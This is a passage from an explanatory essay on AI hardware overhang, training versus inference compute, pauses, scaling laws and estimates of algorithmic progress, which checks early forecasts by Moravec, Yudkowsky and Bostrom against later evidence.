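| 3 years | Bostrom in 1998 ("a few years") | 4 | 3 |
| 15 years | The example above | 1,024 | 181 |
| 20 years | Shulman and Sandberg, for the hardware argument | about 10,000 | 1,024 |
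| 30 years | Sandberg's blog version | about 1 million | about 33,000 |

The 20 and 30 years were upper limits, and software could arrive sooner. But if programmers took all that time, even the hardware argument would imply a very large overhang. Moravec expected about twenty years between cheap humanlike hardware and robots that rival human intelligence, so by this arithmetic his dates imply a hardware surplus of about 10,000-fold. Those dates fit the slow takeoff that people usually associate with the compute-centric view only if weaker programs used the extra hardware along the way.

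The builders could use the surplus to run a thousand copies at once, or to run one copy faster. At a thousand times human speed, a program would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. But extra processors only speed up work that the program can divide among them. If 99% of the work can be divided and 1% has to happen in strict order, a thousand times as many processors make the program only

$$\frac{1}{0.01 + 0.99/1000} \approx 91$$

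times as fast. Running separate copies avoids this limit, but many copies may not be able to do what one better mind can. Yudkowsky pointed out in *Hard takeoff* that four chimpanzees don't add up to one human, although a human brain has about four times the volume. He was more interested in a third use of the surplus, which was to make one mind bigger. Our ancestors' brains grew about fivefold in five million years, while a successful AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

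The size of the surplus also depends on how efficient the first program is. In 1998 Yudkowsky guessed that early AI might need anything from a tenth of the brain's computing power to a hundred times as much. If the 15-year example starts when hardware matches the brain, the same money would buy enough hardware to run 10,000 copies of a program at the low end of that range, but only about ten at the high end. If the builders then made the less efficient program as efficient as the brain, they could run a thousand copies on the same hardware.

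### A modern chess program on old computers

*Measuring hardware overhang*, a LessWrong post of August 2020, tried to measure how large an overhang had been in computer chess, a field with a long record. IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips, beat Kasparov in 1997. The post tested how slow a computer could have been and still played at Kasparov's level if it had run a program from more than twenty years later.

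The program was Stockfish 8, one of the strongest traditional chess engines, which search through possible moves. It played 10,000 simulated matches against slowed-down versions of itself and against older engines, whose known strength helped calibrate the results. To imitate a slower computer, the tester limited how many positions Stockfish could examine in each game. The tester then used old benchmarks to estimate the processor speed that each limit corresponded to, and the year when ordinary computers reached that speed. The speeds could be wrong by about 20%, and the dates by up to two years.

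Kasparov's Elo rating, a measure of chess strength, was about 2,850. On a fast computer, the chess program Stockfish 8 scored about 3,400. It fell to Kasparov's level only when the computer was slowed to 68 MIPS, slightly less than the 70 MIPS of a 486 desktop computer from 1994. With the right program, a home computer could have matched the world champion three years before a supercomputer did. Stockfish 8's largest lead over older leading engines was equivalent to slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of between 100 and 1,000 in computing power.

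Comparing Stockfish with Deep Blue itself gives a larger ratio. Moravec had calculated that Deep Blue did the work of a 3-million-MIPS machine, about 44,000 times the 68 MIPS that Stockfish needed. The ratio is rough because it depends on how he converted the work of Deep Blue's special chips into ordinary instructions. Still, it weakens his use of the match to check his estimate of the brain's computing power, because most of Deep Blue's power turned out to be unnecessary.

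The test has several limits. The tester gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which a 486 could in principle use, but later conceded that this much was almost unheard of at the time. The gap also shrank on still slower machines, because even a very good program can't do much with so few operations. The tester suspected that future programs would never gain more than a factor of about 1,000 on old machines. Leela Chess Zero, a neural network engine, adapted less well to slow hardware. It needed a 200 MHz Pentium to reach about 3,000 points, about twice the computing power Stockfish needed.

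Chess is also much easier to measure than most of what people want from AI. The post suggests repeating the test with speech and image recognition, and says many problems probably have a minimum requirement that cleverness cannot remove. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked the reverse question in July 2021, which was how much computing power an old engine would need to match a new one. The answer could be very different, since programmers design each engine for the computers available at the time.

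The test shows that the hardware of the 1990s had a lot of slack, but not that anyone could have used it then. Programmers improved chess engines over more than two decades as computers got faster, and they may have needed the faster computers to find out which ideas worked. The slack also did not cause a sudden jump, because each new engine was only somewhat better than the last. A fast takeoff requires someone to find most of the slack at once.

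### Would weaker programs use up the slack first?

The two crossing lines show what that would take. Let *A* be the computing power available to the largest project and *R* the amount that AGI needs with the best known methods. Suppose that somebody is always willing to use the largest machine, so AGI arrives as soon as *R* falls below *A*. Just before the final advance, *R* was still larger than *A*. If that advance divides the requirement by *k*, the surplus afterwards is

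$$\frac{A}{R/k} = k \cdot \frac{A}{R} < k$$

The size of the overhang therefore depends more on how large an advance the last idea is than on how many ideas are needed in total. A thousandfold overhang requires a last advance that cuts the hardware AGI needs by a factor of more than a thousand, or a missing idea without which no amount of available hardware would have worked. If the last advance only halves the requirement, the builders can run at most one copy, with less than half of their hardware to spare.

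The bound fails if nobody is using the largest machines for AI. Moravec thought the typical AI program had run at about 1 MIPS for thirty years while supercomputers did other work. A funder who becomes convinced during such a period that an existing method would work can suddenly spend a thousand times as much on it. Spending could jump this way even if no single idea added much to understanding.

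AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) argues that being easy to copy doesn't usually make new software cause a jump, and that this applies to AGI too, because the previous version was also easy to copy. When a company releases a better audio player, people can install it on millions of machines at once, but it replaces a slightly worse player that was already on those machines. Easy copying can make a jump larger if something else has already caused one. If someone had suddenly written human-level software in 2018, it would have been far better than whatever most computers were doing and might have spread quickly, but the jump would have come from the software itself, not from how easy it was to copy.

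AI Impacts also looked at how often technologies leap ahead of their past trend. It found that advances worth more than ten years of earlier progress were rare on measures people care about, and it had verified only about five of them. It was not convinced by any argument that AGI would be an exception, though it considered the question open.

Someone who holds the insight-centric view can answer that a slightly worse version of AGI may not exist. If the missing idea is what makes general reasoning possible, programs without it can't reason generally, however many copies run on the spare hardware. Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees would support this, though he called it only a light suggestion. AI Impacts replied that evolution was not selecting for the things humans excel at, so the comparison doesn't show how quickly engineers who were aiming for those abilities would progress.

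A reader of *Hard takeoff* raised a related objection. Yudkowsky expected the fastest growth to begin when an AI understood AI research well enough to rewrite a textbook on it. The reader thought humans would have to build up the AI's skills to that level one at a time, which might give people years or decades of warning, though the overhang would still be there at the end.

### When training costs far more than running

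Sandberg argued that builders short of hardware could not run many copies of the first AGI. This assumes that running the program takes most of the computing power. For a modern neural network, most of the computing power used before release goes to training, in which a computer adjusts the network's connections over an enormous number of examples. The builders train the network once and can then run it on the same machines.

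Few developers publish figures for the computing needed both to train a model and to run it, but the Chinese company DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-V3, a language model it released in December 2024. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are the words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes. It has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

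By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running takes about two. This gives

$$\text{training} \approx 6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

$$\text{running} \approx 2 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) = 7.4 \times 10^{10} \text{ operations per token}$$

The computation used to train DeepSeek-V3 could therefore produce about 44 trillion tokens, three times as many as the model was trained on. One copy writing 20 tokens a second, several times as fast as a person talks, would need about 70,000 years to write that much. DeepSeek did the main part of the training in under two months on 2,048 chips. If those chips ran the model as efficiently as they trained it, they could keep about 470,000 copies writing at once.

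In practice the chips run it less efficiently, because they spend much of their time moving data and also have to process what users send. DeepSeek published figures for one day in early 2025, when it was serving this model and a related one of the same size. An average of about 1,800 chips of the same type generated 168 billion tokens that day, at 20 to 22 tokens a second for each user. That is equivalent to about 90,000 copies running at once, on slightly fewer chips than DeepSeek had used for training.

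The same arithmetic would apply to an AGI trained in a similar way to DeepSeek-V3. Its builders could run tens of thousands of copies on the day they finished training it, even if hardware had been the bottleneck until then. So the compute-centric view no longer implies that they will have only enough hardware to run one copy of the first AGI. Sandberg's contrast between a slow takeoff limited by hardware and a fast one limited by software depended on how much computing power it takes to run an AI compared with creating one, and deep learning changed that ratio.

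This surplus has limits too. Some models now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If a hard task takes a hundred times as many tokens, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks at once. The surplus also consists of specialised chips rather than all the world's computers. *Measuring hardware overhang* had pointed out that if AGI needs such chips, the large stock of older machines is no use to it, and the overhang is smaller until manufacturers make more.

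AI Impacts had considered this version of the argument in 2018. It distinguished the computation needed to search for a good design, to train a system, and to run the trained system. Searching seemed to need far more than training, and training far more than running, so a successful project might have enough hardware to run a vast number of copies. AI Impacts replied, as it had for the audio player, that the new copies replace slightly worse ones. This reply fits DeepSeek-V3 well, since people were already using earlier language models on similar chips and the new one did not add 90,000 workers. It would fit less well if one model could do a whole job without supervision and its predecessor could not, because the number of useful workers would then go from almost none to tens of thousands in a single release.

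### Would a pause build up an overhang?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Critics replied that a pause could also create an overhang, with hardware left unused because of the restriction and not, as the early writers had feared, because nobody knew how to use it.

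AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) illustrates the argument with a hypothetical five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can immediately train much larger systems than before, and AI may advance extremely fast until it returns to its old trend. Compared with steady progress, this would give safety researchers less time with each new generation of models and society less time to adjust.

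If the computation a given sum buys doubles every 18 months, it grows about tenfold in five years. A ban that covered only large training runs would also leave researchers free to improve their methods on small ones. If they halved the computation needed for a given result every year, they would add another factor of 32 over five years. Together, these gains could give the first large training run after the ban about 320 times as much effective computation as the last one before it, for the same money. Developers who had saved their budgets during the ban could spend more and gain a larger increase.

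It is less clear whether they would catch up. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) compares two simple models. In one, developers return to an underlying curve of progress as soon as the pause ends. In the other, they carry on from where they stopped at the old rate, so a five-year pause delays everything by five years. According to the paper, the truth is probably somewhere in between. The outcome also depends on whether governments lift the limits suddenly or gradually. The critics' argument requires something close to the first model. If developers have to learn from each generation of models before they can build the next, the second is more realistic, because developers with better chips would still lack the lessons of the models they hadn't built.

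AI Impacts searched for precedents among several hundred graphs of technological progress but found no good example. The closest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry elsewhere, but engineers went on improving engines and developed the jet. Private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years before they stalled again, without quite reaching the old trend. Few people were spending much money on such cars, and developers of a more important technology might have adopted the jet sooner.

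Progress in optical cables also paused and then fully recovered, but the cause was a technical problem rather than something outside the field. Engineers needed three changes to work together before they could build the next generation of cables, which took longer than usual and then brought a larger gain. This partly supports the older idea of an overhang, in which a technical obstacle delays progress until it is overcome, but it is little evidence about the effects of bans. A reader of the LessWrong version of the post discussed the US navy between the world wars as another partial case. The other great powers' navies did not show the same pattern, and the size of a navy depends more on the international situation than on technology.

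AI Impacts suggested several reasons why such jumps are rare. Temporary bans often last longer than planned or give way to permanent rules. In 1974, for example, US scientists temporarily stopped experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and strict guidelines replaced the ban the following year. A ban can also drive away investors and skilled people, who may not all come back. AI companies also buy a large share of the most advanced chips, so chipmakers would probably improve those chips more slowly if the companies stopped training large models. Jet engine makers had no such reason to slow down, because record-breaking cars were a negligible part of their market.

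The search is weaker evidence than its several hundred graphs might suggest, because a case is relevant to an AI pause only if an outside obstacle stopped a technology while its inputs kept improving, and the obstacle later went away. AI Impacts concluded that an overhang after a pause was plausible and worth considering, but that progress would more likely resume at the old rate or more slowly.

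Other replies accept that there might be an overhang but question whether it would outweigh the benefits of a pause. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* (2024) points out that a pause gains time whenever superintelligence would otherwise have arrived before the pause ended. Suppose it would have arrived in three years, and a five-year pause is followed by one year of very rapid progress. People then have six years to prepare instead of three, although the rapid progress makes the last year more dangerous. An opponent of the pause has to argue that this extra danger outweighs the three extra years. This is easier to argue if safety researchers can learn very little without access to the most powerful models.

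*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes a position between the two sides. Bostrom asks what timing would be best for people alive now, many of whom a superintelligence might save from illness and death. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, though he warns that badly designed pauses could do more harm than good. Pausing that late would let researchers study the finished system, which answers the worry that they would have nothing to learn from. But it would not remove the overhang, because the builders would already have the hardware to run many copies, and better chips would let them run more by the time the pause ended.

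Other recent proposals also try to limit the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop dangerous training by restricting access to computing power. Unused chips could still pile up unless the rules also covered chip production. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause, and mentions matched reductions in computing power as one way countries could verify an agreement. These reductions would directly shrink a hardware surplus.

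Rodriguez and Cox describe a scenario called Plan A, in which AI would be paused in the mid-2030s, once it outperformed the best human experts, until it was made safe. Countries would hold growth to one doubling a year by trading permits for computing power. If the same limit applied to the computing power in use, a thousandfold surplus would take about ten years to come into service, instead of arriving all at once.

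## How much of deep learning's progress came from computing power?

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, usually by backpropagation. Researchers knew of backpropagation in the 1980s, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used it to train a network to read handwritten digits. But neural networks became the dominant approach in AI only after 2012, when computers were far faster. This seems to favour the compute-centric view, since the main idea came more than twenty years before the hardware it needed. Bostrom's doubt in 1998 that backpropagation would scale was reasonable given the machines he knew. However, the networks that succeeded also learned from far more data and used newer methods, above all the transformer, a network design from 2017 that nearly all language models now use.

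Better methods alone could have made LeCun's network more accurate. In 2022, Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it at its original size and trained it with modern techniques, which cut its error rate by 60% (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024, *Algorithmic progress in language models*).

### AlexNet and the computers of 1997

The turning point came in image recognition. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained a network to sort 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 categories. The network, later called AlexNet, had 60 million parameters. Its five best guesses missed the right category on 18.9% of the test pictures, a considerably lower error rate than earlier programs had achieved. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards sold for video games.

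OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimates how much computation it took to train AlexNet. Training went through 1.2 million pictures 90 times. Classifying one picture takes about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps, each counted as two operations, and learning from a picture takes about three times as much computation as classifying it.

$$(1.2 \times 10^6) \times 90 \times (7.5 \times 10^8) \times 2 \times 3 \approx 5 \times 10^{17} \text{ operations}$$

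The December 1997 supercomputer from which Bostrom extrapolated could have done this much work in about four days at full speed, while a personal computer of the time would have needed about 150 years. Each of the two graphics cards of 2012 had a slightly higher peak speed than the 1997 supercomputer.

This supports Moravec's explanation of why AI had stalled. A fast enough machine existed fifteen years before AlexNet, but AI researchers didn't have one on their desks. However, a team with the supercomputer to itself in 1997 would still have needed a million labelled photographs, which nobody had collected, and newer training methods such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network so that it does not just memorise its examples.

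### From faster chips to bigger budgets

After AlexNet, the computation used in the largest training runs grew much faster than Moore's law. OpenAI found that it doubled every 3.4 months and had grown more than 300,000-fold by 2018. From 1959 to 2012, it had doubled roughly every two years, and at that rate it would have grown only sevenfold by 2018. Better chips contributed, but most of the growth came from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

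The early hardware forecasts did not account for growth in spending. Bostrom noted in 1998 that a supercomputer with twice the power of the best existing one cost $94 million, and concluded that even massive extra funding would buy only a modest increase in computing power in the short term. That was true for anyone who already owned the world's largest machine, but AI researchers started so far below it that they could increase their computing power for years just by spending more.

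In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training programs with rewards), argued that over seventy years of AI research, the most effective methods had been general ones that could make use of more computation. The available computing power hardly changes during a single research project, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. Over a slightly longer period, much more computing power becomes available, and general methods overtake the hand-built ones. Sutton also thought that the contents of minds were "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should therefore build in only the methods for discovering them.

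The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week, in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He pointed out that the designers of the networks that succeeded at image recognition had built in a human idea, that an object looks the same wherever it appears in the picture. A network that had to learn this would need far more computation. Brooks was right about the example, but Sutton's argument can still hold, because an assumption that applies to every image is much more general than a hand-written description of a cat. Even on Sutton's view, progress takes more than computing power. A project like CYC would gain little from a computer a million times as fast, so someone first has to find a method that can use the extra power.

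### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts how much a model will improve if developers make it larger, give it more data, or train it with more computation. For language models, the formula usually predicts the loss, which is lower for better models. A model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.3.

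Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls smoothly as a power of model size, data, and computation, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Within a wide range, the shape of the network, such as its depth and width, made very little difference. A later version of the law has the form

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

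where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The other two terms are the losses from having a finite model and finite data, and experimenters fit the constants *A*, *B*, *α* and *β*.

If developers divide their computation *C* well between parameters and data, the part of the loss above *E* falls roughly as

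$$L - E \propto C^{-\gamma}$$

One published estimate of *γ* is 0.154. At that value, ten times as much computation leaves 10^−0.154, or 70%, of the avoidable loss, and halving the avoidable loss takes about 90 times as much computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which used different data and a different way of dividing text into tokens, measured 0.093, at which halving takes about 1,700 times as much. Returns diminish steeply at either value, which is one reason budgets had to grow so quickly.

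The 0.154 comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Kaplan's team had recommended putting most new computation into larger models. Under the exponents quoted in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a developer with 100 times as much computation should make the model 29 times as large and use only 3.5 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow tenfold. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with the same computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the narrow confidence intervals DeepMind reported for the fitted constants.

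Scaling laws gave developers a reason to spend money, because the laws let them estimate a larger model's loss before paying to train it. But the laws don't predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss, or what loss would amount to AGI. They also don't predict when developers could reach that loss, because they don't describe how fast budgets will grow or chips will improve. And each law applies to one method and one kind of data, so it can't be used to predict whether somebody will find a method that achieves a lower loss with the same computing power.

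### Giving ideas a unit

The early writers had no way to measure insight. Researchers have since found a partial substitute. They fix a level of performance and measure how much less computation each year's methods need to reach it, a reduction called algorithmic progress.

The simplest way to measure how much algorithms improved is to train old and new designs to the same standard and compare the computation each needs. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) uses AlexNet's performance on photographs as the standard. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had in 2012, while hardware doubling every two years would have given only an elevenfold gain. Progress in translation was faster still. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reports that a transformer surpassed an earlier design's results three years later with 61 times less computation.

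For language models, Ho and colleagues used statistics instead of retraining. They collected results for more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token counts for more in later years:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{a(Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{b(Y - Y_0)}$$

Here *Y* is the year of the model, *Y*₀ is a reference year, and the fitted rates *a* and *b* measure how fast methods improved. They found that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, methods became about 2.8 times as efficient each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3 times.

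At this rate, better methods would have produced a gain of about 22,000 times from 2014 to 2023. Physical computation grew about a millionfold in the same years. Together, they increased effective compute 22-billion-fold, and physical computation accounts for 58% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues also estimated how much each factor had reduced the loss, averaging over the possible orders of the improvements. By that measure, larger models and datasets accounted for 60–95% of the improvement and better algorithms for 5–40%.

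The research institute Epoch AI has continued the series for physical computation. It estimates the training computation of each notable model in its database, either from the model's size and data or from the number of chips and how long they ran. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimated that training computation for leading language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, a billion times as many as AlexNet.

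Epoch AI also estimates that training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, and that since 2023 the performance a dollar buys has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year. Their product, 5.2, is close to the measured growth in computation. The periods do not match exactly, but on these figures rising budgets account for about three-quarters of the growth and cheaper computing for about a quarter.

The estimates for algorithmic progress are much less certain. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The error ranges of the published estimates run from 1.1 to about 300 times a year. Newer models are usually larger, so it is hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of size. Companies also rarely publish how much computation they used. Ho acknowledged Parker Whitfill's criticism that the 2024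 study might have overstated the rate severalfold because it treated all laboratories as having equally good methods at any one time. Ho's best guess was still tenfold a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), gives an even higher figure for how quickly the computation needed to match an existing model falls.

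Some of the agreement between estimates is also misleading. Several sources give a rate of about threefold a year, but one of them, *The Price of Progress* (2025), measures the cost of running models rather than training them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the matching figures describe quite different things.

If physical computation grows fivefold a year and methods improve tenfold, computation accounts for 41% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. At the ends of Ho's interval, its share would be 70% or 29%. People who forecast AGI from effective compute therefore rely on an annual growth estimate that could be wrong by a factor of several. None of these estimates of algorithmic progress covers the acceleration in pretraining that OpenAI reported in November 2026.

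### Do better ideas work on small computers?

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether a long series of inventions could account for the factor of 22,000 by training small transformers and removing modern features one at a time. Most features saved less than half of the computation. All the changes they tested, including the switch from the LSTM (an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time), gave a combined gain of 7.9 times, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous allowances for improvements they could not test, the total gain at small scale was less than 100 times.

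They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. To reach a fairly poor level of performance, it needed 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM, and to reach a better one, 29 times less. This happens when two methods have different exponents in their scaling laws. If the avoidable loss falls as *C*^−*p* for the old method and *C*^−*q* for the new one, the saving at equal performance grows as

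$$\text{saving} \propto C^{\,1 - p/q}$$

where *C* is the computation the old method would need. With invented exponents of 0.06 and 0.09, the saving grows as the cube root of *C*. A thousand times as much computation then makes the same idea worth ten times as much, although nobody has improved it.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to about 10^22 operations, a typical scale for notable models in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers increased efficiency 352 times, and changing from Kaplan's recipe to Hoffmann's increased it another 3.7 times. Smaller improvements brought the total gain to 3,360 times, but the two large changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000, and better data or untested inventions may explain the gap.

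Their result changes what a yearly rate of algorithmic progress means. Suppose developers adopted the transformer in 2017, had no further ideas, and trained larger models every year. Their methods would seem to improve every year when compared with LSTMs, because larger models benefit more from the transformer, but would show no improvement when compared with earlier transformers.

The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, so the result depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude to the scale that matters, and it is sensitive to the fitted exponents. Few people have tried to train very large LSTMs well, so better settings might narrow the gap. Other evidence suggests that scale was not the whole explanation. Ho noted that models had improved over the year before his review without much growth in training computation.

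### A test that separates models from data

Ho thought better training data might explain much of what earlier studies had called algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge had argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers had moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text, and often to text generated by other models for training.

Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They took one published model design and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At 10^19 operations, the improvement in data from 2019 to 2025 was worth 12 times as much computation, and the improvement in model design 3.7 times. Changing both together was worth about 15 times as much, or 1.57 times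 a year. Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44 times, so the combined gain was again smaller than expected.

| What the estimate covers | Factor per year | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical computation, leading language models since 2020 | 5 | 4–6 | Epoch AI |
| Algorithmic progress, 2012–2023, statistical fit | 2.8 | 1.8–5.3 | Ho and colleagues |
| Algorithmic progress, 2012–2023, rebuilt from known inventions | 2.1 | Not given | Gundlach and colleagues |
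| All software progress, including later stages of training | 10 | 2–50 | Anson Ho for Epoch AI |
| Matching an ability that an earlier model already had | 60 | Not given | MIRI |
| Better model designs, 2019–2025, small models | 1.24 | 1.19–1.29 | Patel and Han |
| Better data, 2019–2025, small models | 1.51 | 1.45–1.57 | Patel and Han |

The ranges differ in kind. Patel and Han's cover one standard deviation and leave out several known sources of error. Their models were also very small, and they suspected that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from worse text.

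They warned against concluding that work on models had hardly mattered. Much of it was meant to let researchers use larger computers, not to save computation. As networks grew, training became unstable or ran out of memory, and researchers found ways around these problems. A test on small models can't measure the value of that work.

Data is hard to place in the old dispute about hardware and insight. Much of the knowledge that Hanson had asked Moravec about came from people who wrote on the Internet for their own reasons. Processing that text then required both ideas and computing power.

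### Why nobody can divide the credit exactly

Gundlach's figures suggest that an LSTM trained with 10^22 operations would perform about as well as a modern transformer trained with a few times 10^18. Without the newer methods, developers would therefore have wasted most of the growth in computing power. But the same figures suggest that researchers in 2012 would have gained less than a factor of 100 if they had received all the newer methods and no extra computing power. The effects multiply, so asking what percentage of the progress came from each is a little like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that even multiplication is too simple, because some improvements have no effect until there is enough computation to use them.

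Computing power also helps people find ideas. Kaplan's team got the balance between model size and data wrong partly because their experiments were too small. Hoffmann's team corrected it by training hundreds of models, some with 16 billion parameters. Ho and colleagues estimate that the correction reduced the computing power needed by a factor of two to four. Ho also quotes Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Other ideas can look bad at small scale but good at large scale. For example, training a model as weak as GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time.

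But some of the most important ideas took little computing power to test. OpenAI estimated that the experiments in the original transformer paper, published in 2017, took about 8 × 10^18 operations, only 16 times as many as AlexNet. In the same year, DeepMind used about 300,000 times as much computation as AlexNet to train AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. A small group could still make a decisive discovery in 2017, but finding out how valuable it was took far more money.

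Ideas also affected how much computing power people bought. Researchers had to invent ways to divide training among thousands of chips. OpenAI reported that larger training runs had limited value between 2014 and 2016 because researchers had not yet done this. The scaling laws were also a discovery, and companies paid for larger runs because of them.

### How the early claims held up

Moravec claimed that capable AI would follow fairly soon after brain-level hardware, and the claim has held up well, at least in its loose form. He expected cheap machines with 10^14 operations per second in the 2020s. By early 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, AI systems could do tasks that take people hours. Moravec was also right that progress would depend on the machines AI researchers could afford.

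Matching the brain's estimated power proved neither sufficient nor necessary for progress, though. A supercomputer passed 10^14 operations per second in 2005 without any breakthrough, while AlexNet ran on two cards with a combined power of about a thirtieth of that. Each of the 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 sustained about 3 × 10^14 operations per second for nearly two months. That exceeds Moravec's estimate for the brain, but one chip alone would have needed about 300 years to train the model. The total computation used for training mattered more than the speed of any one machine, and Moravec had not based his dates on that total.

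Yudkowsky claimed in 2002 that a designer would have to supply many specialised parts, and that claim has held up badly. A transformer is a stack of nearly identical layers, and during its main training it learns only to predict the next token. Nobody writes separate parts for grammar, arithmetic, or chess. A trained network may still contain specialised parts, so he could be right that intelligence needs them, but training can produce them without a designer. Bostrom's guess that a few learning rules could build most of what a mind needs was closer, although he expected those rules to come from neuroscience and replace backpropagation.

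Hanson expected progress to come from many small insights. That was mostly wrong for the architecture of language models if Gundlach's extrapolation is right, because two large changes mattered far more than all the small ones together. Hanson's expectation fits training data better, because people improved the data through years of collecting, filtering, and testing.

In 1999 Yudkowsky also denied that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough. Since then, a fairly simple method with enormous amounts of hardware and text has produced programs that write, code, and answer questions on almost any subject. He had expected a new paradigm to make calculations based on computing power useless, but Astral Codex Ten found that, as of 2026, no such shift had occurred and the scaling laws had mostly held. In 1999, however, nobody knew which simple method to use. A billion-fold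 increase in computing power that year would have gone to LSTMs and other designs that gain much less from it, and they would have had only a small part of today's Internet to learn from.

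## Did compute-based forecasts improve once training was counted?

The oldest hardware forecasts can now be checked. In 1988 Moravec expected a $10 million machine to perform 10^13 operations per second before 2010. Yudkowsky, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, gave 2008 as the year supercomputers reached that speed and thought Moravec had "just about nailed" it. The largest machines reached it earlier, and Blue Gene/L had passed 10^14 by 2005, within the years Bostrom had given. Kurzweil's forecast was less accurate. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by about 2023, but the chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2024 each cost far more than $1,000 and sustained less than a sixtieth of that speed.

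Moravec's hardware arrived on time, but general AI did not come with it. The fictional Moravec in Yudkowsky's essay expects strong AI in about 2010, and adds that even if his estimate of the brain's computing power is a thousand times too low, the error would delay it by only ten years, to about 2020. Strong AI had not arrived by either date.

In hindsight, Moravec was wrong to count only the computing power needed to run a mind and leave out training. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on the kind of computer that runs it would have taken tens or hundreds of years.

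Yudkowsky did not think Moravec should have noticed that he had left out training. In 1988 a programmer wrote a chess program and then ran it, with little or no training in between. As late as 2007, the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged the results of 107 separate models. Nobody had a standard way to get better results by adding computation, so its designers didn't train one much larger model instead. If Yudkowsky is right, Moravec left out training because he could not foresee which idea would work, and better arithmetic would not have prevented the omission.

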